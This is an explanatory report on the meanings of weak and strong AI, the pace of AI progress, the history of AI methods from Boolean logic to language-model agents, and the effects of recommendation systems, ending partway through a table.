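# Weak AI, strong AI and their different effects on society

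## What do "weak AI" and "strong AI" mean?

In current usage, weak artificial intelligence (AI) does a limited range of tasks, such as recommending films or translating text, and people use it as a tool. Strong AI, which remains hypothetical or disputed, would match or exceed people at nearly all cognitive work. Writers on the future of AI tend to expect weak AI to improve in small steps and change one industry or habit after another, much as earlier software did. They tend to expect a machine that surpassed people at nearly everything, perhaps within a short time, to change the whole of society at once. People comparing these views often misunderstand each other, partly because the two terms have changed meaning since a philosopher introduced them in 1980.

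### Searle's distinction

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) of the University of California, Berkeley, asked what computer simulations of human thinking could teach us about the mind, not how they would affect jobs or industries. He used "weak" or "cautious" AI to mean the view that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind because it lets psychologists formulate theories more precisely and test them more rigorously. He used "strong" AI to mean the view that a computer with the right program really is a mind. On this view, the computer literally understands things, and its program explains how people understand them. Searle accepted the weak claim, at least for the purposes of the paper, and argued against the strong one.

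Searle's example was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. Suppose a man in a story orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Most people asked whether he ate it will answer no, although the story doesn't include that detail. Schank's program could give the same kind of answer because it stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. Supporters of strong AI in Searle's sense took this to mean that the program understood the story.

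Searle replied with a thought experiment known as the Chinese room. He imagines himself, knowing no Chinese, locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand back in response to others, based only on their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call the batches a script, a story and some questions, and they call the symbols he hands back answers. In time he follows the rules so well that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, yet he does not understand a word. Searle argues that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so it understands nothing either. The "systems reply", which he heard at Berkeley, grants that the man understands no Chinese but holds that the whole system, which includes the man, the rulebook and the scratch paper, does. Searle answered that the man could memorise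 the rules and do every step in his head, and he would then contain the whole system but still not understand Chinese.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes the debate as inconclusive. It recounts a 1990 exchange in which Paul and Patricia Churchland replaced the lone man with many people working in parallel, each doing a small part of the processing, as a neuron does. Nobody would expect any one of these people to follow the conversation. Searle answered that a gymnasium full of them would understand no more Chinese than he did alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* separates a narrow conclusion, that programming can make a computer appear to understand language without real understanding, from a broader one, that human minds are not computer-like systems at all.

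Neither conclusion has much bearing on the economy, because Searle assumes from the start that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. A firm with Chinese letters to answer could therefore use the room and get the same replies, and the person who used to write them would lose the work whether or not anything in the room understood Chinese. Searle also extended the thought experiment to a robot, whose camera feeds symbols to the man inside and whose limbs move according to the symbols he gives out, so the point applies to manual work too. On Searle's assumptions, a program with no understanding could do every job.

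A critic of AI might argue instead that a system without understanding must eventually give bad answers. That is a reasonable suspicion, but it is a prediction that people can test by measuring the system's performance. It also differs from Searle's argument, in which the answers are faultless.

The philosopher David Chalmers thinks that Searle's objection fails, but he does not try to refute it when discussing very capable machines. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) stipulates that "intelligence" means behaviour and the disposition to behave in certain ways. He argues that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were truly conscious or intelligent.

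Searle later partly agreed. In 2014 he reviewed *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about machines far more capable than people. A commenter in Forumite's *Searle vs Bostrom* (2022), an online discussion thread, quotes him as saying that appropriate behaviour is enough "for many purposes", and that if a computer can fly airplanes, drive cars and win at chess, nobody need care that it is not conscious. Searle made an exception for danger, arguing that anyone who fears a malicious superintelligence must assume its malice is real, which would require consciousness. The commenter was unpersuaded, because Searle's argument starts from the contrast between a person and a laptop's spell-checker, which does not show that no computer could ever pursue harmful goals in the sense that worries Bostrom. The commenter seems right as far as effects go, since a chess engine wins without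 any desire to win in Searle's sense. Whether a machine has a mind matters very little to its effect on wages, though it may matter a great deal to what people owe the machine.

### From minds to tasks

The terms took on a new meaning as researchers and journalists grew more interested in what machines could do. *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, Scientific American's review of Bostrom's book, uses "strong AI" as another name for "general AI". Its benchmark is the range of things one ordinary person can do, such as playing different games, serving on a jury and planning for retirement. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2022), an international vocabulary for the field, also records the change, in a clause titled "From strong and weak AI to general and narrow AI".

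"Narrow" and "general" describe how many kinds of task one system can handle. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, a narrow AI system focuses on defined tasks to address a specific problem, while a general one handles a broad range of tasks with a satisfactory level of performance. According to a note in the vocabulary, many people use "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, in a stronger sense, for systems that can perform all the tasks a human can. Most of the current argument about whether general AI exists concerns systems that can perform a broad range of tasks but not all of them. The vocabulary deliberately leaves out Searle's question. According to another note, the word "knowledge" in its definitions does not imply any act of understanding.

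A system's level, meaning how well it does something compared with people, is a separate matter. The most ambitious term for level is superintelligence. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all fields, among them social skills, general wisdom and creative work in science. The definition leaves open what the intellect is made of (a computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue) and whether it has any experiences. It excludes companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects. Although they can do things that no individual can, they are worse than one person at many tasks. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

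Bostrom's definition combines scope with level, since a system has to excel in practically every field to qualify. Chalmers uses a single scale of intelligence. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. This scale assumes that intelligence is one quantity and that people can compare it across very different systems, which Chalmers acknowledges others may reject. His lowest category also shows that "human level" is an ambiguous phrase. A machine with the abilities of an average adult would be an astonishing scientific result, but it could not replace a tax lawyer or a structural engineer, because the average adult could not do so either. For questions about work, it is more useful to compare a machine with the people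 who now do the job.

The three senses come apart as soon as one applies them to particular systems. The table below includes an agent, which here means an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through other software, as opposed to answering one request. An agent told to arrange a business trip, for example, would search for flights, compare them with a calendar, book one and file the receipt. (ISO/IEC define the term more loosely, as an automated entity that senses its environment, responds to it and acts to achieve its goals, which on a generous reading takes in a thermostat.)

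| System | A mind, if Searle is right? | Scope | Level compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | No | One game | Far above the best players |
| Film recommender | No | One task: ordering films by what a viewer will probably choose | Hard to compare; no staff of people could do it for millions of viewers |
| Translation program | No | One task, in many languages | Covers more languages than any one person; quality varies with the language and the text |
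| Agent of 2026 | No | Many kinds of work that people do on a computer | Uneven: above most people at some tasks, unreliable at others |
| Imagined system better than people at all cognitive work | No, if it is only a program | All cognitive work | Above the best people throughout |

The answer under Searle's sense is the same in every row. That alone makes it a poor guide to social effects, since no one expects a chess engine and a machine that outdid every scientist to have similar consequences. The chess engine also shows that a system can perform at a very high level without changing much outside its domain. Its scope is one board game, and its effects have mostly stayed among people who play it.

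The film recommender's level is unremarkable, since a friend who knows someone's taste may well choose a better film for that person on a given evening. The program matters because it arranges choices for many people at once, which is not captured by its scope or level. A "weak" AI can therefore still be consequential.

AI agents in 2026 fit neither modern term well. They handle too many kinds of tasks to be weak AI as most people picture it, but they are too inconsistent to match people across nearly all cognitive work, as strong AI would. Whether they count as general depends on which tests one accepts. Weak and strong are better understood as the ends of a wide spectrum, and a system can move along it without anyone being able to say exactly when it became strong.

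### Kind and pace

Scope and level describe what a system can do at a given moment. How long it takes to reach a level is a separate question, and Chalmers treats it separately in his argument for superintelligence. The argument has three premises: there will be AI before long, AI+ soon after, and AI++ soon after that, provided that no disaster or deliberate choice prevents it. He takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, and regards both as cautious. He thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable for the later steps, and notes that some people would put the last one at days or less.

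When human-level AI will arrive is a separate question from how quickly AI will advance afterward. In 2010, Chalmers wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought progress might be fast once it arrived.

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, and a slow one lasts years to decades. The decades that Chalmers allows for his later steps therefore amount to a slow takeoff, even though his paper defends the idea that machines will far surpass human intelligence. The argument for expecting any takeoff is that capable machines might do the research that produces still more capable ones, and it rests on assumptions of its own.

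There are four combinations of kind and pace. In the next table, "arrival" means the growth of the ability itself, not diffusion, which is the spread of a technology through firms, institutions and habits after its invention.

| | Gradual arrival (years to decades) | Abrupt arrival (days to months) |
|---|---|---|
| **Limited system** | Translation software, which engineers improved over decades | AlphaGo, which went from beating a professional Go player to beating one of the world's best within about five months |
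| **General system** | Imagined: an assistant that masters a few more occupations each year until none are left | Imagined: a human-level system that improves itself into a superintelligence within weeks |

Sudden social change does not require strong AI. Weak AI can cause it if its narrow ability affects something many people depend on. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, was an abrupt advance, but its social effects were modest because few livelihoods depend on Go. A program that was just as limited, but found a quick way to break the encryption that protects bank transfers, could disrupt a whole economy in a week.

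People most often forget the possibility of a general system that arrives gradually. Each year's version would look like an ordinary product update, and employers, schools and legislatures would have time to respond to each one. After thirty years, the machines might still do everything that a sudden superintelligence would do after a few weeks. Anyone who says that AI will transform work completely but slowly is describing this case, and neither "weak AI" nor "takeoff" in the popular sense of a sudden explosion is a good label for it.

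The usual contrast between weak and strong AI compares limited systems that improve gradually with a general system that arrives abruptly. It leaves out limited systems that arrive abruptly and general systems that develop gradually. Because the kind of system and the pace of progress change together, the comparison can't show which of them causes a given effect on society. Job losses, for example, would call for different policies depending on the cause. If the trouble is that machines can do everything, slower progress only postpones it. But if the trouble is that people have no time to retrain, a general system that took forty years to mature might do less harm than a limited one that eliminated a single large occupation in a year.

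### The terms from here on

In this report, weak AI, also called narrow AI, means AI that does a limited range of tasks and that people use as a tool. Strong AI means AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work, whether or not it has a mind. This report uses "superintelligence" in Bostrom's sense and names Searle wherever it uses his older senses of weak and strong AI. None of these terms implies anything about speed.

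The economic term "general-purpose technology" can cause confusion because it also contains the word "general". It means a technology, such as electricity, that most industries use and that brings its full benefits only after they have reorganised around it. "General" here refers to the range of uses. An electric motor has no cognitive abilities, and a large collection of weak AI tools could make up a general-purpose technology even if none of them were general in the sense of the tables above. People who regard AI as a technology of this type can therefore expect it to reach nearly every part of the economy. They differ from those who expect a fast takeoff chiefly over what sets the pace, which they think is the time that firms and institutions need to reorganise.

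## How did AI get from mathematical logic to language models?

The history of AI helps show whether it advances in small steps or in leaps. It begins about a century before the first electronic computers, when mathematicians tried to turn reasoning into a kind of calculation. Later researchers went through much the same cycle several times. A new method solved one problem and found a commercial use, then reached a limit, so they looked for another method.

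### Reasoning as calculation

In *The Laws of Thought* (1854), the English mathematician George Boole wrote logic as algebra. His letters stand for classes of things, and multiplying two letters gives the things that belong to both classes. If x is sheep and y is horned things, then xy is horned sheep. "All x are y" becomes x = xy, because selecting the y's from the x's leaves all the x's. Substituting y = yz into x = xy gives x = x(yz) = (xy)z = xz, so all x are z, and a person can work this out without knowing what the letters mean.

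In 1937 Claude Shannon, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, showed that engineers could use Boole's algebra to design the relay circuits of telephone exchanges. But the algebra could not express relations, such as "every number has a larger number". In 1879 Gottlob Frege, a German mathematician, had published a notation that could. It had symbols for "every" and "some", and their order distinguished "for every number there is a larger one", which is true, from "some number is larger than every number", which is false. Frege's rules of proof depended only on the shapes of the formulas, so a clerk could check a proof without understanding it, much as Searle's man in the room handles Chinese.

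Logicians then wondered what limits such rules had. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann posed the decision problem, the task of finding a procedure that determines, in a finite number of steps, whether any given statement in this kind of logic follows from given axioms. In 1931 Kurt Gödel damaged the wider hope that axioms could settle every mathematical question. His theorem, in the slightly stronger form logicians now use, is that any consistent set of axioms that covers basic arithmetic and can be listed by a procedure leaves some statements about whole numbers that it can neither prove nor refute.

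Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently settled the decision problem in 1936. Turing first had to define "procedure", which he did by imagining a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a finite table of instructions. The modern version of his argument concerns whether programs ever stop. Suppose a program H could always determine whether a given program stops on a given input. A programmer could then write another program, D, which takes the text of a program, uses H to find out whether that program would stop when run on its own text, and does the opposite. When D runs on its own text, it stops if H predicts that it won't and runs forever if H predicts that it will. H is wrong either way, so it cannot exist. A solution to the decision problem could be used to build H, so the decision problem has no solution either.

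Turing's result rules out a method that works in every case, but not methods that work in many, and nobody has shown that human mathematicians have anything better. The same paper described a machine that could imitate any other when given its instructions, the idea behind the general-purpose computer. Governments paid for the first electronic computers during the Second World War, to break codes and calculate artillery tables.

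### Programs that reason

In 1943, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts connected logic with the brain by treating a nerve cell as a unit that fires when enough of its inputs fire. A unit with two inputs computes "and" if its threshold is two, or "or" if its threshold is one. An input that blocks firing gives "not". A network of such units can therefore compute any formula in Boole's logic. McCulloch and Pitts offered no practical way for a network to learn, so a designer had to choose every connection.

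The field got its name in 1955, when John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer study of "artificial intelligence" at Dartmouth College. They conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They planned to study topics including language, abstraction and self-improvement, and hoped that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer. Their goal was general intelligence, and the limited tools that followed were mostly what researchers managed to build while pursuing it.

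Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw had a working program, the Logic Theorist, by the time of the Dartmouth meeting. They developed it with support from the RAND Corporation, an Air Force-funded research institute. The program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. It worked backwards from each theorem and used rules of thumb to choose which steps to try.

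In 1965 John Alan Robinson published a simpler method for machines, called resolution. The program writes each statement as a list of alternatives joined by "or", so that "every grandmaster plays chess" becomes "x is not a grandmaster, or x plays chess". It then applies one rule repeatedly. When one line contains an alternative and another line contains its denial, the program crosses out both and joins whatever remains. To prove a conclusion, it adds the denial of that conclusion to the premises and searches for a contradiction. Here is a proof that Judit, a grandmaster, knows the rules of chess:

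| Line | Statement | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x is not a grandmaster, or x plays chess | Premise |
| 2 | x does not play chess, or x knows the rules | Premise |
| 3 | Judit is a grandmaster | Premise |
| 4 | Judit does not know the rules | Denial of the conclusion |
| 5 | Judit does not play chess | Lines 2 and 4, with x = Judit |
| 6 | Judit is not a grandmaster | Lines 1 and 5, with x = Judit |
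| 7 | (nothing left: contradiction) | Lines 3 and 6 |

The premises and line 4 cannot all be true, so anyone who accepts the premises must accept that Judit knows the rules. Robinson proved that whenever a conclusion follows from the premises, there is a contradiction to find, and a systematic search will eventually find it. When the conclusion doesn't follow, the search may never end, as expected from Turing's result.

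In practice, programs got stuck much sooner. With thousands of premises, the number of pairs to try grows so quickly that the computer spends nearly all its time deriving irrelevant facts. Military research agencies had paid for much of the American work, and both the American and British governments cut their support in the 1970s. Methods related to resolution remained in use for a narrower task, checking the designs of computer chips.

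### Expert systems

One way to keep the search small was to choose a narrow subject and fill the program with an expert's knowledge of it. Edward Shortliffe and his colleagues at Stanford University did this in the 1970s with MYCIN, which identified bacterial infections and recommended antibiotics. It contained several hundred if-then rules, each with a number showing how strongly the evidence supported its conclusion. In one test, specialists judged treatments for ten meningitis cases without knowing who had proposed them. They found 65% of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable, a slightly higher share than for any of the Stanford physicians tested. Medical research grants paid for MYCIN, but hospitals never adopted it for routine care.

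Digital Equipment Corporation sold computers in many different configurations, and its staff often left out a cable or chose parts that didn't fit together. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote XCON, a program that completed and checked the orders. The company estimated that XCON saved it tens of millions of dollars a year, and the program's success helped start a boom in expert systems during the 1980s.

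Expert systems failed badly on cases their rules didn't cover. McCarthy pointed out in 1984 that MYCIN, given a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would die of dehydration first. MYCIN had no rule about dehydration and could not detect that the case was outside its field. XCON was hard to maintain because engineers had to keep revising thousands of rules as the company changed its products. Adding more rules made an expert system larger without giving it common sense, and many firms lost interest by the end of the 1980s.

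### From rules to statistics

Handwritten rules were particularly bad for recognizing speech, because the same word sounds different depending on who says it and where. In the 1970s, a group at IBM under Frederick Jelinek began to estimate probabilities from recordings and text instead of writing rules. IBM researchers later applied the same approach to translation, using the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in English and French.

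To translate a French sentence f, IBM's program looked for the English sentence e with the highest P(e) × P(f | e). Here P(e) is the probability of e as a piece of English, and P(f | e) is the probability of f as a French translation of e. By Bayes' rule, their product is proportional to the probability that e is the right translation of f. Splitting the problem this way helped because the program could estimate P(e) from English text alone, which is far more plentiful than translated text. Dictation and automated telephone services paid for much of the work on speech. Web companies later paid for work on translation, search, and the recommendation systems that rank films and products.

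Counting words also had limits. A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows 8 trillion three-word sequences, most of which appear in no collection of text, and a three-word window cannot connect a verb to a subject ten words earlier. Neural networks seemed likely to do better because they could find useful patterns that nobody had specified. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a training method that works out how much each connection in a network contributed to an error and adjusts it slightly. In an early application, banks used neural networks to read handwritten cheques in the 1990s.

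For most other tasks, researchers lacked data and computing power until the web provided the data and graphics chips provided the computing power. Video gamers had paid for the development of these chips, which do the many simultaneous multiplications that neural networks need. In 2012 Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a network called AlexNet in the ImageNet competition, where programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Each program had five guesses per photograph, and AlexNet missed the right label about 15% of the time, against about 26% for the runner-up. Technology companies soon adopted the method for photo search and speech recognition.

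Translation also prompted the next advance. The neural networks used for it processed a sentence one word after another, which made training slow and weakened the influence of distant words. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, which processes all the words at once. For each word, it computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It then compares the word's query with every word's key, and gives each word a weight proportional to exp(q·k/√d), where q is the query, k is the key and d is the length of the lists. The network uses these weights to average the values. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", a trained network can give "trophy" a large weight when it processes "it". Because the network compares every word with every other, doubling the length of a text quadruples this part of the computation.

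### Language models, reasoning and agents

OpenAI and other developers trained transformers to predict the next word in huge amounts of text. The task is narrow, but grammar, facts and some reasoning help with it, and the resulting models could translate, summarise and write computer code without separate training for each job. Further training on human ratings made them better at following instructions. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, subscriptions and business contracts began to pay for larger models. The models still tended to fail on problems with many steps, because they started answering immediately.

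In September 2024, OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and its developers train it by rewarding sequences of steps that end in a correct result. An agent adds a loop in which the model issues a command, other software carries it out, and the model uses the result to issue the next command. Programming has been the main commercial use, partly because a computer can test whether code works. Long tasks remain hard because mistakes accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects an error will complete a hundred-step task correctly only about 37% of the time. This is one reason researchers now measure agents by the length of the tasks they finish.

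Formal logic has returned as a way to check this work. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a computer verifies every step of a proof using the kind of rules Frege had in mind. In the November 2026 newsletter *AI #196*, Zvi reported that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Anthropic then reportedly used Claude to cut the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A newsletter item is thin support for such a large claim, but other people can check a Lean proof by machine.

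### The AI effect

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* records that some people long took skill at chess as a sign of general intelligence. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Many people then decided that chess did not require real intelligence. This tendency to stop calling something AI once a machine can do it is known as the AI effect. It also applies to tasks such as route planning and cheque reading, which most users regard as ordinary software.

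Bailey offers a good explanation in *Reframing the "AI Effect"*. People assumed that a machine would need many general abilities to play chess, as humans do, but weak AI was enough. Bailey concludes that such successes are no evidence of progress towards strong AI, and that researchers should stick to problems they can formulate for weak AI. The first conclusion is right about Deep Blue, whose methods were of little use elsewhere. Language models cast some doubt on the advice, because predicting the next word is a very narrow problem, yet it produced systems with a very wide range of uses.

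The AI effect also distorts how people see AI's history. If people stop calling a problem AI once it is solved, the field appears to have achieved almost nothing before language models, and their arrival looks more sudden than it was.

### Has progress been incremental?

Even with many intermediate steps, progress may not have been smooth, since some of the steps may have been enormous. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group last substantially updated in 2020, looked for such jumps in 38 technological trends, from the size of ships to the power of explosives. The group calculated how many years early each new record came. Suppose a measure stands at 600, has been rising by two units a year, and reaches 800 five years later. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, so the record came 95 years early.

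Ten events produced clear jumps equal to more than a century of earlier progress. Nuclear weapons advanced the energy released per weight of explosive by about 7,000 years of earlier progress. About a third of the trends had at least one such jump, but AI Impacts had chosen trends that seemed likely to jump, so the share for technology in general is probably lower.

The research summarised in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) found no jump of even ten years' worth of progress in either of the two AI trends it covered. The rating of the best chess program rose so steadily between 1984 and 2018 that a gain worth four years, in 2008, stands out. AlexNet was less than ten years ahead of its trend, but this is a much weaker result because the trend consisted of only two years of competition results. Ten years is also a very demanding threshold in a field as young as image recognition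 by neural networks. Grace acknowledges that two AI trends are not very many.

Go is a better example of a leap. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) recounts that Go programs improved gradually for years before AlphaGo suddenly surpassed the best human players.

Language models need a different measure because any single test soon becomes too easy. Epoch AI, a research organisation, finds that scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, tend to reach their ceiling within one to three years. Its Epoch Capabilities Index therefore combines nearly 40 benchmarks into one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 on this scale, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

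Progress on this index has sped up. Epoch AI first fitted a line with a single bend to the best scores from late 2021 to late 2025. In that fit, the rate rose from about 8 to about 15 points a year in April 2024, though the speed-up could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.1 times. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) then compared several kinds of curve on four measures and found strong evidence of acceleration on three. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions overall. A later Epoch AI analysis, with data to September 2026, put the rates at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others.

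The two accounts differ slightly on timing. The latest plausible date for the bend is August 2024, just before the first reasoning models appeared. The difference may arise because a continuous line cannot jump, so the fitting method has to start the steeper part early to reach the higher scores.

Epoch AI's fitted lines also allow a comparison with AI Impacts' older trends. In September 2024, the line for reasoning models began nearly 5 points above the line for other models, a jump equal to about nine months of progress at the earlier rate. A ten-year jump would have required more than 60 points, which is more than the gap between GPT-4, released in March 2023, and the best models of November 2026. By the standard AI Impacts applied to ships and bombs, language models have improved smoothly, though their rate of improvement more than doubled. Such changes of pace are common in Grace's data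 too. Of 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, 14 had a jump at one of the changes, though she calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

The latest scores may point to another acceleration. In November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported a record 174 points for Claude Fable 5.2, and Zvi's *AI #195* noted that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had matched it. The September trend implied about 168 for early November, with a 90% range of roughly 164 to 174, so the new record is at the top of that range. The comparison is less exact because Epoch AI has changed the statistics behind the index, as Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. According to Globaia, the evaluation organisation METR estimated in the same month that progress at Anthropic had about doubled, but warned that the public had to rely on its judgement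 more than would be ideal.

Twice as many points a year on the index may not mean twice as much progress. *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI, compares the index with IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not represent the same gain in ability as the step from 115 to 130. The acceleration may also be confined to certain subjects. The three measures on which Epoch AI found it focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train models on the results. The fourth measure, a set of machine-learning problems that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, although it had little data from before the reasoning models.

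### Smooth curves and sudden uses

Steady improvement can still surprise people. ArnoldIT's *AI, Horses, and Chess Masters* (2026) quotes Andy Jones, who puts the long-run gain of chess programs at 50 points a year on the Elo scale. He says that a grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 and to lose 90% ten years later.

The Elo formula makes it possible to check this. A player who is d points stronger than an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), with a draw counting as half a win. An expected score of 90% requires a lead of about 380 points. At 50 points a year, a program would need about fifteen years to go from 380 points behind to 380 ahead. In ten years, the grandmaster's expected score would fall from 81% to 19%. The starting date also fits poorly with Deep Blue's victory in 1997, unless Jones means ordinary computers. Jones somewhat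 understates how long the change took, but his main point is right that programs improved for decades and the reversal between human and machine took only a small part of that time.

Success on a particular test follows a similar curve. In a mathematics index that accompanies its April report, Epoch AI models the chance that a system answers a question correctly as σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the system's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong systems from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. With a = 1, a system two units below a question's difficulty succeeds 12% of the time, and each further unit of ability raises that to 27%, 50%, 73% and then 88%. A bank that must have a clerk recheck every cheque gains little from a cheque-reading system that is right 73% of the time. Even if the system improves steadily, the bank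 may save nothing until errors are rare enough to drop most of the rechecking, when most of the savings come at once.

Grace found the same mechanism in aviation. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909, but its range was far too short to cross the Atlantic. Aeroplanes gained speed and range for sixteen years without affecting the record for an Atlantic crossing. When Alcock and Brown made the first non-stop flight in 1919, they travelled about four times as fast as the fastest liner, an improvement that would have taken more than a century at the old rate of progress.

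A jump in some measure can also have little practical value. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and ran at a loss for years. Penicillin, which almost everyone counts as a breakthrough, caused no sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis. The previous treatment already worked, and penicillin's main advantage was being much less unpleasant to take.

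Grace suggests that an observer could have predicted one of the largest jumps, the arrival of intercontinental missiles in 1957. Rockets were improving faster than aeroplanes, and a missile has to travel several thousand miles an hour to cross an ocean, so the speed record for delivering a weapon was bound to jump once rockets had the range. Forecasting AI in the same way would require knowing in advance what score on an index corresponds to a usable tax adviser or laboratory assistant, as an observer of rockets could know the distance across the Atlantic.

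## What have recommendation systems done to people and politics?

Billions of people used recommendation systems every day long before they used language models, so researchers have had more time to measure the effects. These systems predict how a person will respond to each item, then rank the items. The prediction is a technical problem, but the ranking depends on what the company wants to achieve.

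### Predicting what people will like

Matrix factorisation, the best-known method for predicting ratings, starts with a table of ratings that has a row for each user and a column for each film. Most cells are empty because nobody has seen more than a small part of the catalogue. The method assumes that a few hidden traits explain everyone's ratings, and it gives each user and each film one number per trait. It predicts a missing rating by multiplying the user's number by the film's number for each trait and adding up the results.

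In the example below, three people have given three invented films scores out of five, and one score is missing. The trait numbers are in brackets.

| | *Car Chase* (2, 0) | *The Wedding* (0, 2) | *Spies in Love* (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (2, 1) | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Ben (1, 2) | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Cleo (0.5, 2) | 1 | 4 | ? |

Ana's predicted rating for *Car Chase* is 2 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 4, which matches the rating she gave. Cleo's predicted rating for *Spies in Love* is 0.5 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 2.5, so the program would probably recommend something else. A person might call the two traits "action" and "romance", but the program works only from the ratings. Other trait numbers would fit the ratings equally well, such as those we get by doubling all the users' numbers and halving all the films'. But any two-trait solution that fits these eight ratings exactly also predicts 2.5 for the ninth.

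No exact fit exists with real data. The program starts with random numbers and gradually adjusts them to reduce the sum of (r − p·q)² + λ(|p|² + |q|²) over all known ratings. Here r is a rating, p is the user's list of numbers, q is the film's list, and λ sets the size of a penalty on large numbers. The penalty stops the program from inferring an extreme taste from two or three ratings.

Matrix factorisation became famous through the Netflix Prize. In 2006 Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, offered $1 million to anyone who could reduce the error of its predictions by 10%. It released about 100 million ratings of nearly 18,000 films by 480,000 customers, which covered little more than 1% of the possible pairs of customer and film. The team that won in 2009 blended hundreds of models and cut the typical error from about 0.95 stars to 0.86. Netflix used some methods from the competition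 but never the full winning blend, because the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work.

Newer systems also use the order in which people watch things. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) presents a research model of Netflix viewers built with a simpler relative of the transformer. The model estimates a viewer's current tastes from their history, so it does not need to store a separate list of numbers for each of two million people.

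### Choosing what to rank by

Suppose a system predicts that 10% of viewers will click on video A and watch it for one minute on average, while 4% will click on video B and watch it for eight minutes. A company that ranks by clicks will put A first. If it ranks by expected watch time, the same predictions will put B first, because B averages 0.32 minutes per viewer and A averages 0.1. YouTube switched from clicks to watch time in 2012 because ranking by clicks had rewarded videos with misleading titles and pictures. Watch time has a drawback too, since it rewards whatever people find hard to stop watching.

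Most companies combine several predictions and weight each one. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports that Netflix optimises for signals such as plays and "thumbs" ratings because they help predict whether subscribers will stay. A company funded by advertising has more reason to maximise the time people spend on its service.

The choice of objective can greatly change what people see. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compared the first 100 posts that users of the social network X would see in its algorithmic feed and in a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from followed accounts first. Posts in the algorithmic feed had 13,212 likes on average, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. Posts by news organisations were 58% less likely to appear in the algorithmic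 feed, and posts by political activists were 27% more likely. A company that ranks posts by likes and comments could get a result like this without any view about journalism, if news reports attract fewer of them than activists' posts do.

### How much recommendations add to viewing

Companies often report how much of their business comes through recommendations. *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2019) cites Netflix's statement that 75% of viewing came from some sort of recommendation, and a later company estimate that its system was worth more than $1 billion a year. Aridor and colleagues put the share at about 80% for the first half of 2026, when people watched 97 billion hours. But these shares are a poor measure of what recommendations add, because nearly everything on the Netflix home page counts as a recommendation, and someone who found a film there might otherwise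 have searched for it.

Zielnicki and colleagues tried to estimate the difference. They fitted their model to 35 days of viewing in the United States in early 2025, then simulated what would happen if Netflix replaced its system with a simpler one. The table shows the changes in engagement, meaning the chance that a user watches anything on a given day, and in concentration, which rises as viewing shifts to fewer titles.

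| Replacement system | Engagement | Concentration of viewing |
|---|---|---|
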